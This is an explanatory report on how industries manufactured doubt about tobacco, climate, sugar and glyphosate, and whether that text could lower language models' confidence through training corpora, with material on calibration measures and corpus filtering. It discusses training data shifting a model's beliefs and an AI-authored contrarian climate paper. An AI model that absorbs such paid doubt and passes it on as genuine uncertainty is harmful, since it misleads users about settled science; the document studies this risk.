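# Manufactured doubt in AI training data and its effect on model confidence

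## What manufactured doubt, training corpora and calibration are

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large collections of text, most of it copied from the web. Tobacco, fossil-fuel, sugar and chemical companies have paid for text that makes well-supported findings look uncertain, and much of it is now online. If that text affects the models, it may change their confidence in an answer before it changes the answer itself.

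Smoking causes lung cancer. IARC's *List of classifications by cancer site or type* (2026), from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, lists tobacco smoking under lung cancer with "sufficient evidence in humans", the agency's top grade. A language model will almost certainly also say that smoking causes lung cancer, but its confidence can vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model gives this answer a probability of 85% and adds that some researchers dispute the link, while a second model, trained on the same text minus everything the cigarette companies paid for, gives it 99%. The companies' text has then lowered the model's confidence by 14 points, though its answer is still right. The claim that manufactured doubt affects a model's confidence is about this difference between the same model trained with and without the paid text. A doubtful answer alone proves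 little, because a model can hedge for reasons unrelated to any company.

### Manufactured doubt

Manufactured doubt is text that an interested party produces or pays for to make a well-supported finding look uncertain. Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021), in *The science of spin*, use the term more broadly, for any deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to serve an agenda, often a financial one. They compared five groups: the tobacco, coal and sugar industries, the herbicide maker Syngenta, and the Marshall Institute (a think tank that played down global warming) together with scientists close to it. They counted 28 tactics, five of which every group used: attacking the design of unwelcome studies, recruiting reputable people, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated or absolute language, and trying to influence governments and laws.

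The narrower definition is more useful for language models because only text can enter a training corpus, the text a model first learns from. Private lobbying produces little text for a web crawler to copy. Four of the five groups suppressed unwelcome results, which keeps out evidence that the corpus might otherwise have contained.

Manufactured doubt differs from honest dissent in its purpose. In *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, Biddle and Leuschner (2015) define dissent as objecting to a conclusion, especially a widely held one. They hold that dissent can clearly benefit science, but that some dissent impedes progress. In *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, de Camargo (2026) distinguishes the two by motive: a denialist campaign produces uncertainty on purpose, because a scientific consensus threatens some interest. De Camargo adds that a conflict of interest does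 not automatically disqualify a result. Proving motive usually requires internal documents, which are plentiful for the tobacco industry. Where such proof was missing, Goldberg and Vandenberg had to infer intent from the wording of other writers' accounts.

Manufactured doubt is hard to identify by searching a training corpus, because "More research is needed" reads the same in a careful paper and in a trade association's press release. A search can find contrarian claims, which reject or cast doubt on an established finding, regardless of who makes them or why. Showing that a company paid for one requires evidence from outside the text.

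Checking for falsehood does not help much either. In the 1950s a research committee with tobacco funding sent bimonthly pamphlets to hundreds of thousands of journalists, doctors and policymakers. According to Zócalo Public Square's *How Powerful Interests Use Science to Sway Public Opinion*, the committee filled them with real studies, many of them independent of the industry, selected because they found no link between tobacco and cancer. A reader could check every study and still be misled about the evidence as a whole. Similarly, exercise research funded by a soft-drink company can be sound and still draw attention away from sugar. Other campaign text contains hardly any factual claims, only a demand for more certainty than science can supply. De Camargo lists the demand for 100% certainty among the standard tactics.

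Manufactured doubt differs from ordinary error in its pattern as well as its motive. People who get a fact wrong by accident tend to get it wrong in different ways, while a campaign repeats one story across many documents. A falsehood that follows a single rule or story is a consistent error. There are reasons to expect consistent errors to affect a learning system differently from scattered mistakes.

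### What counts as settled

Whether an answer is "well-supported" needs to be judged by someone other than the person testing the model. A question therefore counts as settled here if a recognised expert assessment answers it at its highest grade of confidence or evidence. Two bodies publish grades for large numbers of statements.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a confidence scale from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). Report authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. They use the two ratings to judge confidence as very low, low, medium, high or very high. A separate likelihood scale defines terms by probability, with "likely" meaning at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and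 "virtually certain" at least 99%. The guidance rules out reading the confidence levels as probabilities, so "high confidence" cannot be converted to a figure such as 80%.

IPCC authors may also state a finding as plain fact, without a confidence label, when the evidence for it is overwhelming. Tests of models can miss these findings. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) used a set of 8,094 IPCC sentences that end in a confidence label. Such a set leaves out the unlabelled statements of fact, which are the panel's most settled findings.

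The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts agents into four groups. Agents include chemicals, infections, occupations and habits. The counts come from IARC's online database as of July 2026.

| Group | Wording | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 |

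IARC (2019) puts an agent in Group 1 whenever there is sufficient evidence that it causes cancer in humans. Sufficient evidence in animals also qualifies an agent if there is strong evidence, from exposed people, that it acts on the body as carcinogens do. Group 3 often means that nobody has done the research, and it is not a finding of safety. Some lists, including the one in Lacombe and colleagues, have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic", which the current scale lacks. Experts with a conflict of interest may join the discussion but take no part in the evaluation, so the groups are a reasonable standard for judging industry claims.

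An IARC group grades the evidence that something can cause cancer, not how much cancer it causes. The standard example, used in Science Media Centre Spain's *Eating bacon causes cancer, according to the WHO*, is that processed meat and tobacco are both in Group 1, although smoking is far more dangerous than eating bacon. A campaign can exploit this difference. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by a factor of only about 1.2, and according to *The Science for Profit Model*, the tobacco industry called for the rejection of any evidence that did not show at least a doubling. That rule would exclude the finding on second-hand smoke, even though IARC gives its top grade to the evidence that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer. Anyone testing a model also has to separate the two questions, because a low number for second-hand smoke may reflect doubt about whether it causes cancer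 or may be a fair answer about the size of the risk.

A question can be the target of a doubt campaign and still be unsettled. One of Goldberg and Vandenberg's five cases is Syngenta's herbicide atrazine and its effects on the hormones of aquatic animals. For cancer, IARC lists "limited evidence" that atrazine causes one type of lymphoma, so a model is right to hedge on that question. Expert bodies can also be wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn their own authors that groups tend to converge on a view and grow overconfident in it. "Settled" therefore means settled according to the best assessment on a given date.

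### From web page to model

A training corpus starts with a crawl, in which software follows links and copies the pages it finds. Many developers begin from Common Crawl, a free public archive of crawled pages. Other software then extracts the text from each page's code and layout. Deduplication removes repeated passages, and filters discard text the developers do not want.

*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) documents these steps for an open corpus of three trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. More than two trillion come from Common Crawl, and the rest include scientific papers, Wikipedia, books, code and Reddit posts. In the first stage, software dropped pages that did not look English and deleted very common paragraphs, which cut 175.1 terabytes of web data to 27.7. Most of the deleted paragraphs were headers and navigation menus. This step would probably also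 remove a notice of who funds a website if it were repeated on every page, but keep the site's articles.

The quality filters came next, and one of them removed paragraphs that do not end in punctuation. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) describes similar rules for C4, an older corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. C4's makers removed lines of fewer than three words, documents of fewer than five sentences and any page with a word from a list of obscenities. About one token in nine survived, 156 billion out of 1.4 trillion. None of the filters that the two papers describe tests whether a statement is true or who paid for it. An edited, punctuated essay from a think tank would probably pass such rules more easily than a patient's forum post. Soldaini and colleagues object to the term "quality filter" because the criteria behind such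 filters are "inherently ideological".

Deduplication can affect the dose, which is the number or share of training documents that carry a given claim. If fifty sites repost a press release word for word, deduplication may remove most of the copies, but it would leave in fifty rewritten versions.

A model trained on the finished corpus assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that did come next. If a phrase such as "the link between smoking and cancer is" continued with "proven" in 90 documents and "disputed" in 10, and nothing else told those documents apart, the best prediction would be 90% for "proven" and 10% for "disputed". Real documents also differ in style, topic, apparent source and other ways that a model can detect, so the probability it gives "disputed" may not match the share of documents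 that use the word. Still, the basic way paid text could lower a model's confidence is by increasing that share.

This stage produces a base model. Developers then turn it into an assistant by post-training it on example conversations and ratings of its answers. Post-training can make the model more or less cautious, whatever the corpus contained. To study how particular documents affect a model, researchers often use continued pretraining, in which they train an existing model to predict the text of documents they choose, because this takes far less computation than training a new model from scratch.

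### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. For a perfectly calibrated model,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

for every value of $p$, so that of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right. Real models miss this, and the usual measure of how far they miss is the expected calibration error. One sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_m$ in it:

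$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five at 90% confidence and five at 60%. It gets four of the first five right and two of the other five. The gaps between accuracy and confidence are $|0.8 - 0.9| = 0.1$ and $|0.4 - 0.6| = 0.2$. Each bin holds half the answers, so the calibration error is $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$.

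An overall figure like this can hide underconfidence on a particular topic. Suppose the model gives 80% confidence on each of ten questions. Five are about smoking, and it gets them all right. The other five are about other subjects, and it gets three right. Eight of the ten answers are correct, so the calibration error is zero, even though the model is 20 points too unsure about smoking and 20 points too sure about the other subjects. Finding manufactured doubt therefore requires computing the gap between confidence and accuracy for each topic and keeping its sign.

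Experts grade many scientific statements instead of simply marking them true or false. Expert-graded calibration is the match between a model's confidence in a statement and the grade an expert body gave it. Since the IPCC's confidence levels are not probabilities, the formula above does not apply to them directly, but a test can check whether the model picks the right level or ranks statements in the right order.

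There are three common ways to read a model's confidence.

- **Token probabilities.** One asks a yes-or-no question and looks at the probabilities of the two words. If "yes" gets 0.90 and "no" 0.06, the model's confidence in yes, out of the two, is $0.90/0.96$, or about 94%. The figure can shift with the wording of the question, and some developers do not release the probabilities.
- **Stated percentages.** One asks the model for a number. This works with any chatbot, but the number is itself predicted text and need not match the token probabilities.
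- **Hedging words.** One grades phrases such as "may" or "the evidence suggests", which are what users actually read. The words can be a poor guide to accuracy. Lacombe and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding "I'm certain" to a prompt gave 40% correct answers and adding "I think" gave 47%.

The three readings can give different results for the same answer. A model might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 and then write a paragraph for each side of the smoking question, as if the sides were comparable. This false balance would show up only in the third reading.

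### The causal chain

For a campaign to lower a chatbot's confidence through training, five things have to happen in order.

1. Someone publishes the campaign's text, or text that repeats its claims, where a crawler can reach it. A paper pamphlet from the 1950s counts only if somebody scanned it or later web pages took up what it claimed.
2. A crawler copies the page, or the text enters by another route, such as a collection of scientific papers.
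3. The text gets through deduplication and filtering in a large enough dose to matter.
4. It changes the base model, so that the model's confidence differs from what it would have been without that text.
5. The change outlasts post-training and shows up in the answers people get.

Evidence for one link does not establish the next. Company archives can prove who wrote a text and why, which no model test can do, but they cannot show whether a model learned anything from it. A search of an open corpus can establish the third link only for that corpus, and Soldaini and colleagues found that the makers of leading commercial models disclosed little or nothing about their own corpora. An experiment that plants doubtful text in training data can show that the fourth link is possible at a certain dose, but not that any real campaign reached that dose.

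Factors other than training data also affect a chatbot's answers. Many chatbots, for example, use retrieval, which means they look up documents while answering. A chatbot that retrieves a think tank's page can repeat the doubts published there even if the page was never in the training corpus.

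## What industry documents show about how doubt was produced

Internal documents provide evidence about the first step in the causal chain, in which an interested party gets a text published. They can show who ordered the text, what it cost and what the buyer wanted from it. Only a few industries' documents have become public, usually through lawsuits, leaks or donations to universities. The tobacco industry's collection is by far the largest.

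### Tobacco

In January 1954, most of the big American cigarette makers ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers, responding to reports that tobacco tar had caused cancer in mice. The companies said they believed their products did not injure health and promised to fund research into the question. The same year, six manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the committee offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines how company lawyers helped choose which outside projects received funding.

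The Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, once ran an advertisement that consisted of a leading article reprinted from the business magazine *Barron's*, so the same words existed as both journalism and paid publicity. An industry text in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Smoking and health a potpourri of industry thought* (2025) records the advertisement.

In private, executives treated the evidence as a threat to manage. In July 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, assessed the damage the US Surgeon General's coming report might do. When the report came out in January 1964, Philip Morris president George Weissman called it a "propaganda blast". Weissman proposed that the industry seek a mild federal labelling law to head off action by the states, in a memo described on SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's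 Report on Smoking*.

The best-known document, a 1969 Brown & Williamson proposal for putting editorial text into cigarette advertisements, contains the line "Doubt is our product". As quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, its author saw doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and as a means of establishing a controversy. In a second step, which people quote less often, the company could then "put across the real facts about smoking and health". A campaign on this plan would leave both statements that the matter is in dispute and claims that favour smoking. A corpus search for only the claims that favour smoking would miss much of the campaign's text.

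Brown & Williamson's papers became public in several ways. Merrell Williams, who worked for one of the company's law firms, stole documents that included Yeaman's memo. Two lawyers, Dick Scruggs and Mike Moore, then leaked them to Congress. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received papers from an unknown sender called "Mr. Butts", as PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo* recounts. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), which introduced a series of journal articles on the papers, also drew on the private files of a former officer of British American Tobacco. Lawsuits and congressional subpoenas later forced the release of many more documents, and the UCSF Industry Documents Library now hosts 14 million tobacco company documents.

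The US government used such documents in its own lawsuit, *United States v. Philip Morris USA*. In August 2006, after a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the main cigarette companies had broken federal racketeering law by conspiring for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court upheld most of the ruling in 2009. The judgment is better evidence of intent than any single memo, because the companies could contest the documents and call their own witnesses. Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections, which they eventually did, including on their own websites, so the web now holds some company text that states the dangers plainly.

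Tobacco lawyers' arguments also changed. In *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (Medical Xpress, 2007), the historian Robert Proctor described companies telling courts that everyone had always known smoking was harmful, so smokers had only themselves to blame. Text written for that defence would, if anything, make a model more confident that smoking is dangerous, so industry funding alone does not show which position a document supports.

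### Fossil fuels

In 2015 InsideClimate News and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that Exxon's scientists had warned of global warming in internal papers since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil then released some of the papers. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 journal publications by company scientists and compared the forecasts with the temperatures that followed. They found 16 temperature projections, dated 1977 to 2003, in seven memos and five published papers. Twelve of the 16 came from models that company scientists had built or run, mostly with academic partners.

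A projection counted as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for its difference from the observed trend included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63%) met this test. Several came from the same graph, and counting each graph or table once gives 10 of 12 (83%). A second method, which accounts for emissions not following the assumed path, gives 75% by either count. The average projected warming was 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as in independent academic and government models.

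The company expressed much less certainty in public. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that there was no "sufficient scientific understanding of climate change to make reasonable predictions". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of greenhouse gases would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". *Denial, Disinformation, and Doublespeak* (Supran, 2024), written testimony to the US Senate, contrasts this with a 1982 Exxon projection that put the difference at 1.3°C. An earlier comparison of the company's papers with its advertisements found the same discrepancy.

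ExxonMobil rejects the charge. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, told a congressional hearing in 2021 that the company's statements had always matched the general scientific consensus, and the company has accused Supran and Oreskes of publishing "manufactured" science for a political campaign. Supran and Oreskes have both given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, but their comparison of forecasts with temperatures does not depend on their good faith, since anyone can repeat it. The comparison is weaker evidence that Exxon kept its forecasts secret, because five of the 12 documents were journal articles. Training data that includes scientific papers may well contain Exxon's accurate forecasts along with its public doubts.

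A plan drafted in 1998 gives the clearest account of how an industry meant to produce text. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil and gas trade association, circulated the draft that April. Staff from Exxon, Chevron, an electricity company and several advocacy groups had helped write it. Someone leaked it to an environmental group within weeks, and the *New York Times* reported it. A speaker had attacked it in Congress by 27 April (Congressional Record, 1998).

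As Walker (1998), in *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan*, put it, victory would come when recognition of uncertainties in climate science had become part of the "conventional wisdom". The team planned to:

- recruit and train five scientists who were new to the public debate
- send reporters kits of fact sheets and peer-reviewed papers that undercut the mainstream view
- supply newspapers with a "steady stream" of opinion columns and letters signed by scientists
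- found a data centre as a non-profit educational foundation, with a website and grants for advocacy
- develop school materials with the National Science Teachers Association

The budget was $600,000 for the media work (excluding paid advertising), $300,000 for outreach to officials and schools, and $5 million for the data centre over at least two years. Walker's draft names five organisations that might hand out the money, including the Marshall Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both think tanks.

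The plan's writers asserted that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the Kyoto treaty on emissions, and that environmental groups had misrepresented the science. They did not describe their own work as deceit, and some of them may have believed these claims. Exxon is harder to excuse, because one of its staff helped write the plan, which said nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, 16 years after Exxon's own scientists had projected the warming. The document is a draft written to seek funding, so it proves what its writers intended but not that anyone wrote the columns or built the website.

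Between 1992 and 2017, ExxonMobil gave $39 million to 73 organisations that denied climate science, including think tanks, according to Supran's testimony. That averages about $530,000 per organisation over 26 years, a small sum for an oil company. ExxonMobil promised in 2008 to stop funding several such groups, but in 2017 it gave $1.5 million to 11 such groups. Grants like these usually support an organisation's general work, so nobody can work out how many articles the money paid for.

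Payment and text are more closely linked in the case of the astrophysicist Willie Soon. Greenpeace and the Climate Investigations Center uncovered documents about $1.25 million in fossil-fuel money. The documents referred to Soon's journal articles as "deliverables", and many of the articles did not disclose the funding. Soon and several co-authors reply, in Camp Constitution's *Scientists Demand Retraction of AFP Article, Challenge Critics to Public Debate*, that he never personally received oil company money because his employer, the Smithsonian Institution, managed all of it. That answers a charge of personal enrichment but leaves open whether the funders paid for the articles.

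### Sugar

The sugar papers came to light after Cristin Kearns, a dental researcher, searched Google in 2010 for the name of a sugar trade body and the word "archives". The search led to the University of Illinois, which held the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had advised the industry until 1971. Kearns identified 319 relevant documents there, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (2015).

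In 2016 Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz reported that the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group, had paid Harvard nutrition researchers $6,500, about $50,000 in 2016 dollars, for a review of diet and heart disease. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the review in 1967 without mentioning the foundation. The review discounted the evidence against sugar, and *In defense of sugar*, a later study of the industry's publicity, adds that it overstated how certain the evidence against saturated fat was. If such a text affected a language model, it could make the model less confident that sugar contributes to heart disease and more confident that saturated fat does. A test that asked only about sugar would miss the second change.

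A follow-up, *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* (2017), presents evidence that in 1970 the foundation withheld results from animal research that suggested a possible link between sugar and bladder cancer.

The historians David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer dispute the larger story. "There was no 'smoking gun,'" they say in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), a summary from Oppenheimer's university. According to getAbstract's *Was There Ever Really a "Sugar Conspiracy"?*, they point out that food producers of all kinds had paid for influential nutrition studies since the Second World War. The journal did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest until 1984. Johns and Oppenheimer also argue that by the 1960s a coalition of leading scientists already saw dietary fat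 as a likely cause of heart disease, based on extensive research. One of the Harvard reviewers, Mark Hegsted, had published on saturated fat and cholesterol in 1965, before taking the sugar money, according to *The Reality Behind the 'Big Sugar' Conspiracy Theory* from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

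The historians are more persuasive about influence than about the payment. Secret funding was ordinary, since other companies did the same, but it was still secret. The documents cannot show, however, that the Harvard researchers would have written something different without the money. They also cannot support Glantz's statement, in Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, that the review and its companion delayed a scientific consensus "for decades". The same article reports that there was still no consensus on sugar as a cause of heart disease, so the question is not settled in the sense used here.

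### Methods and the text they leave

*The Disinformation Playbook*, by the US advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, describes similar methods in many industries but attributes them to a small minority of companies. Five of these methods produce text, each adding a different kind to the web.

| Method | Example | Text it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Funded review | The 1967 sugar review | A journal article, its abstract in databases, and later papers that cite it |
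| Ghost-writing | A 2000 review of the weedkiller glyphosate that, court papers suggest, Monsanto staff helped to write | An article under academics' names that reads like any other |
| Front groups | The data centre in the API plan | Reports, fact sheets, opinion columns and blog posts, often on several sites |
| Selective citation | The API plan's press kits | Accurate summaries of real studies, with the contrary studies missing |
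| Calls for more research | The 1954 Frank Statement | Statements that the science is uncertain, much like those in honest papers |

Front groups probably leave the most text that a crawler can copy. Their articles are free to read, professionally edited and meant for wide circulation. Journal reviews are often paywalled, so a crawler may get only the abstract, but other writers cite them for decades. The individually written letters to newspapers in the API plan would survive deduplication better than its syndicated columns.

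Calls for more research are the hardest to trace to a campaign. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates this with three quotations calling for more evidence before acting, with the subjects blanked out. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress about an AI bill. It is hard to tell which is which without the footnote. Their similarity does not show that the three had the same motive, and Casper and colleagues warn against lumping together everyone who asks for more evidence.

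None of these records gives the total amount of text the campaigns produced. Walker's draft came closest by proposing to track the percentage of media articles that raised questions about climate science, but it contains no results. The size of an archive doesn't show the size of a campaign either. Researchers have far more tobacco documents (14 million) than documents from the Adams sugar files (319), mainly because court cases forced tobacco companies to release their papers.

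There is also little evidence about how doubt affected readers. The API team cited a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", 58% of whom said they were more likely to oppose the Kyoto treaty after hearing that some scientists doubted the human role in climate change. The survey suggests why the team thought doubt would work, but it measured the effect of one sentence in a poll, not of any published campaign.

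The documents offer no evidence of an effect on language models. In *Big Tobacco May Be Influencing AI-Generated Content Online*, the tobacco-control campaign STOP argues that models could have learned from decades of industry-funded science, corporate publicity and advertisements made to look like articles. This is plausible, but STOP doesn't measure it. The web also contains the leaked memos, the court findings and many histories of the campaigns. The phrase "Doubt is our product" may appear in training data mostly on pages that condemn it, so even a complete count of industry text would not show whether the data as a whole pushes models toward the industry's claims or away from them.

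### New doubt written with AI

In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published *A Critical Reassessment of the Anthropogenic CO₂-Global Warming Hypothesis* (Grok 3 beta, Cohler and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists Grok 3 beta, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as lead author, ahead of four people including Willie Soon. The journal accepted it 12 days after submission. The paper concludes that natural causes, such as changes in the sun, explain recent warming better than carbon dioxide does.

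One of the paper's main arguments uses a roughly correct number in a misleading way. It treats human emissions as negligible because people emit about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, some 4% of the 230 billion that enter the air from all sources. That comparison leaves out the carbon that nature removes from the air, which is more than nature adds. By the paper's own figures, the oceans and land absorb about 8 of the 10 billion tonnes that people emit, so the other 2 billion build up in the air every year.

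In the paper's statement of contributions, the human authors write that Grok 3 produced the entire manuscript and most of the ideas. They say they pointed out "critical oversights", such as missing papers by Soon and the physicist Hermann Harde, after which the model revised its assessment. They also say they had to correct numerous errors in its references. In the final version, 10 of the 47 references list Soon or Harde as an author. Harde is also the journal's editor-in-chief, according to the Bangkok Post's *Experts warn 'AI-written' paper is latest spin on climate change denial*. The paper's source for a key claim about the sun's output is a report by Soon and two colleagues, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

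The authors say that Grok 3 "drove the research". Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who investigates scientific misconduct, objected that they had not released their prompts. They refused to do so, arguing that nobody asks human scientists to reveal their thought processes. The comparison is weak, because a prompt is an instruction to a tool and belongs in the methods section. Judging by what they did disclose, at least part of the doubt came from the people in the conversation, so the paper is poor evidence of what Grok 3 had learned in training.

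They also report that they had no outside funding. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, the paper is a contrarian claim and does not count as manufactured doubt, regardless of Soon's earlier funding. It has spread widely. A blog post promoting it drew more than a million views, and Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* describes how a news site picked it up within days. The Alaska Legislature's website hosts a copy, and a filter for unreliable sites would be unlikely to exclude a government domain.

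The American Chemistry Council, the trade association of US chemical makers, funds an AI tool for checking claims of causation in studies of health risks. Tony Cox, a risk analyst who has also worked with Philip Morris, developed it. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a "Causal Research Assistant"* (2025) describes the tool, which uses models such as ChatGPT to separate what a study's data show from its authors' assumptions and then suggests improvements. The stated aim is to make the analyses used in regulation more objective. A trial with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few of them took part. Cox extended the project in September 2024 to handle groups of related papers and again in April 2025 to check studies against a standard list of reporting requirements, with an end date of June 2026.

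*Pollution Industry Using AI to Make the Case for More Pollution* (Wilkins, 2025) quotes Itai Vardi of the Energy and Policy Institute, a watchdog group, who says the industry is handing the work of hired scientists to a machine to give it "an image of unbiased neutrality". The article, which is openly hostile, also reports that Cox had the idea after a long exchange in which ChatGPT agreed only after some persuasion that fine particle pollution does not cause lung cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classifies particulate matter in outdoor air as carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), so ChatGPT's initial resistance was justified. *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*, from Environmental Health News, reports the more general worry that the tool could delay regulation.

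Much of what the tool checks for is legitimate, since observational studies do sometimes mistake correlation for causation. The bias could come from which studies people choose to check, or from how strict a standard the tool applies. The tobacco industry, for example, demanded that an exposure at least double a risk before the risk counted. A fair test would run the tool on studies that found harm and on studies of similar quality that found none, with the funders' names removed, and compare how severe its criticisms were.

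Users upload papers and get reviews back, so a review would reach a training corpus only if someone published it. But Cox's near-term goal is to automate the analysis of whole groups of papers, "ideally, entirely". If that works, a critique that once took a paid expert days or weeks would cost very little, and a campaign could publish hundreds, each worded differently enough to survive deduplication.

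## Traces of these campaigns in journals, think-tank sites and Wikipedia

Company archives show how firms produced doubt, but rarely where the text went after publication. To find out, researchers have traced the citations of a single paper, counted claims on think-tank sites and blogs, and compared what a company wrote for different readers. This work is mostly about publication, the first link in the causal chain, but it is somewhat relevant to the second, how text enters a training corpus.

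### A ghostwritten review of glyphosate

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Its listed authors, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under expected conditions of use. They thanked Monsanto scientists in the acknowledgements but named none as an author.

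In 2017 a lawsuit over glyphosate, Roundup's active ingredient, made internal Monsanto emails public. *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks withdrawn papers, quotes a Monsanto employee's email about a planned paper. The employee suggested keeping the cost down "by us doing the writing", while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", and added that the company had handled the 2000 review the same way. In a 2001 email, a Monsanto scientist asked whether the "team of people" who had worked on the review could have Roundup polo shirts, according to the campaign group U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*.

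Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and the Harvard historian of science Naomi Oreskes tracked references to the review in academic papers, policy documents and Wikipedia in *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025). They used AI because nobody could read every policy document and Wikipedia edit, Kaurov explained in AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic*. They found that the review was in the top 0.1% of academic literature on glyphosate by citations. Counts of the citing papers range from 614, in the Web of Science database, to 1,311, a figure the toxicologist Ian Shaw gives in Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. The counts probably differ because databases cover different publications.

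Kaurov and Oreskes report in their Undark essay, *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*, that most of the papers citing the review do not mention its origins. The "vast majority" of the government and policy documents they examined also cited it uncritically. Neither the essay nor U.S. Right to Know's summary of the study gives a percentage.

Some of those citations are easier to excuse than others. In 2011, a Canadian Forest Service publication cited the review when addressing whether glyphosate causes cancer, and called such reviews the most credible sources available. Its writers could not have known about the emails, which became public in 2017. The emails were already available in 2024, when Health New Zealand's guidelines for public health officers cited the review as support for glyphosate's low acute toxicity, meaning that a single exposure does little harm.

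Several Wikipedia articles also cited the review. Kaurov and Oreskes found in the editing history that several editors had tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but higher-level editors kept it out. Defenders of the citation argued that the review had passed peer review and had not been retracted, both of which were true at the time. In 2018 another editor asked why people were pushing so hard for this source when "more authoritative sources exist". On one discussion page, someone who worked in farming in southern France described a safety meeting at which a man quoted the Wikipedia article to argue that glyphosate does not cause cancer.

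Wikipedia is part of Dolma and many other training corpora, so a company's draft could plausibly reach a language model through it. Kaurov and Oreskes make the same point, but they don't report testing a chatbot in their accounts of the study. Kaurov's statement to AgFunderNews that AI "inherits the biases from Wikipedia" was therefore a prediction.

This case is also hard to generalise from, because the review is among the most cited works on its subject and a lawsuit happened to expose how it was made. Kaurov called it "just a random paper" that he and Oreskes had picked for a study of ghostwriting, but most ghostwritten papers probably have fewer readers, and their origins stay secret.

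Wikipedia's editors can also correct errors. In 2022, editors of its climate change articles found outdated science or misinformation in about 50 of 143 articles and fixed most of it, according to *COP LOOK LISTEN ISSUE 09* (2025), a newsletter from the coalition Climate Action Against Disinformation (CAAD). AgFunderNews reports that Wikipedia's citations of the glyphosate review have declined since its retraction. But developers train models on copies of Wikipedia from a particular date, so a model may learn from a version that editors have since corrected. A Google search after the retraction also found an unretracted version of the review on a US National Institutes of Health website.

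### The retraction and the case against it

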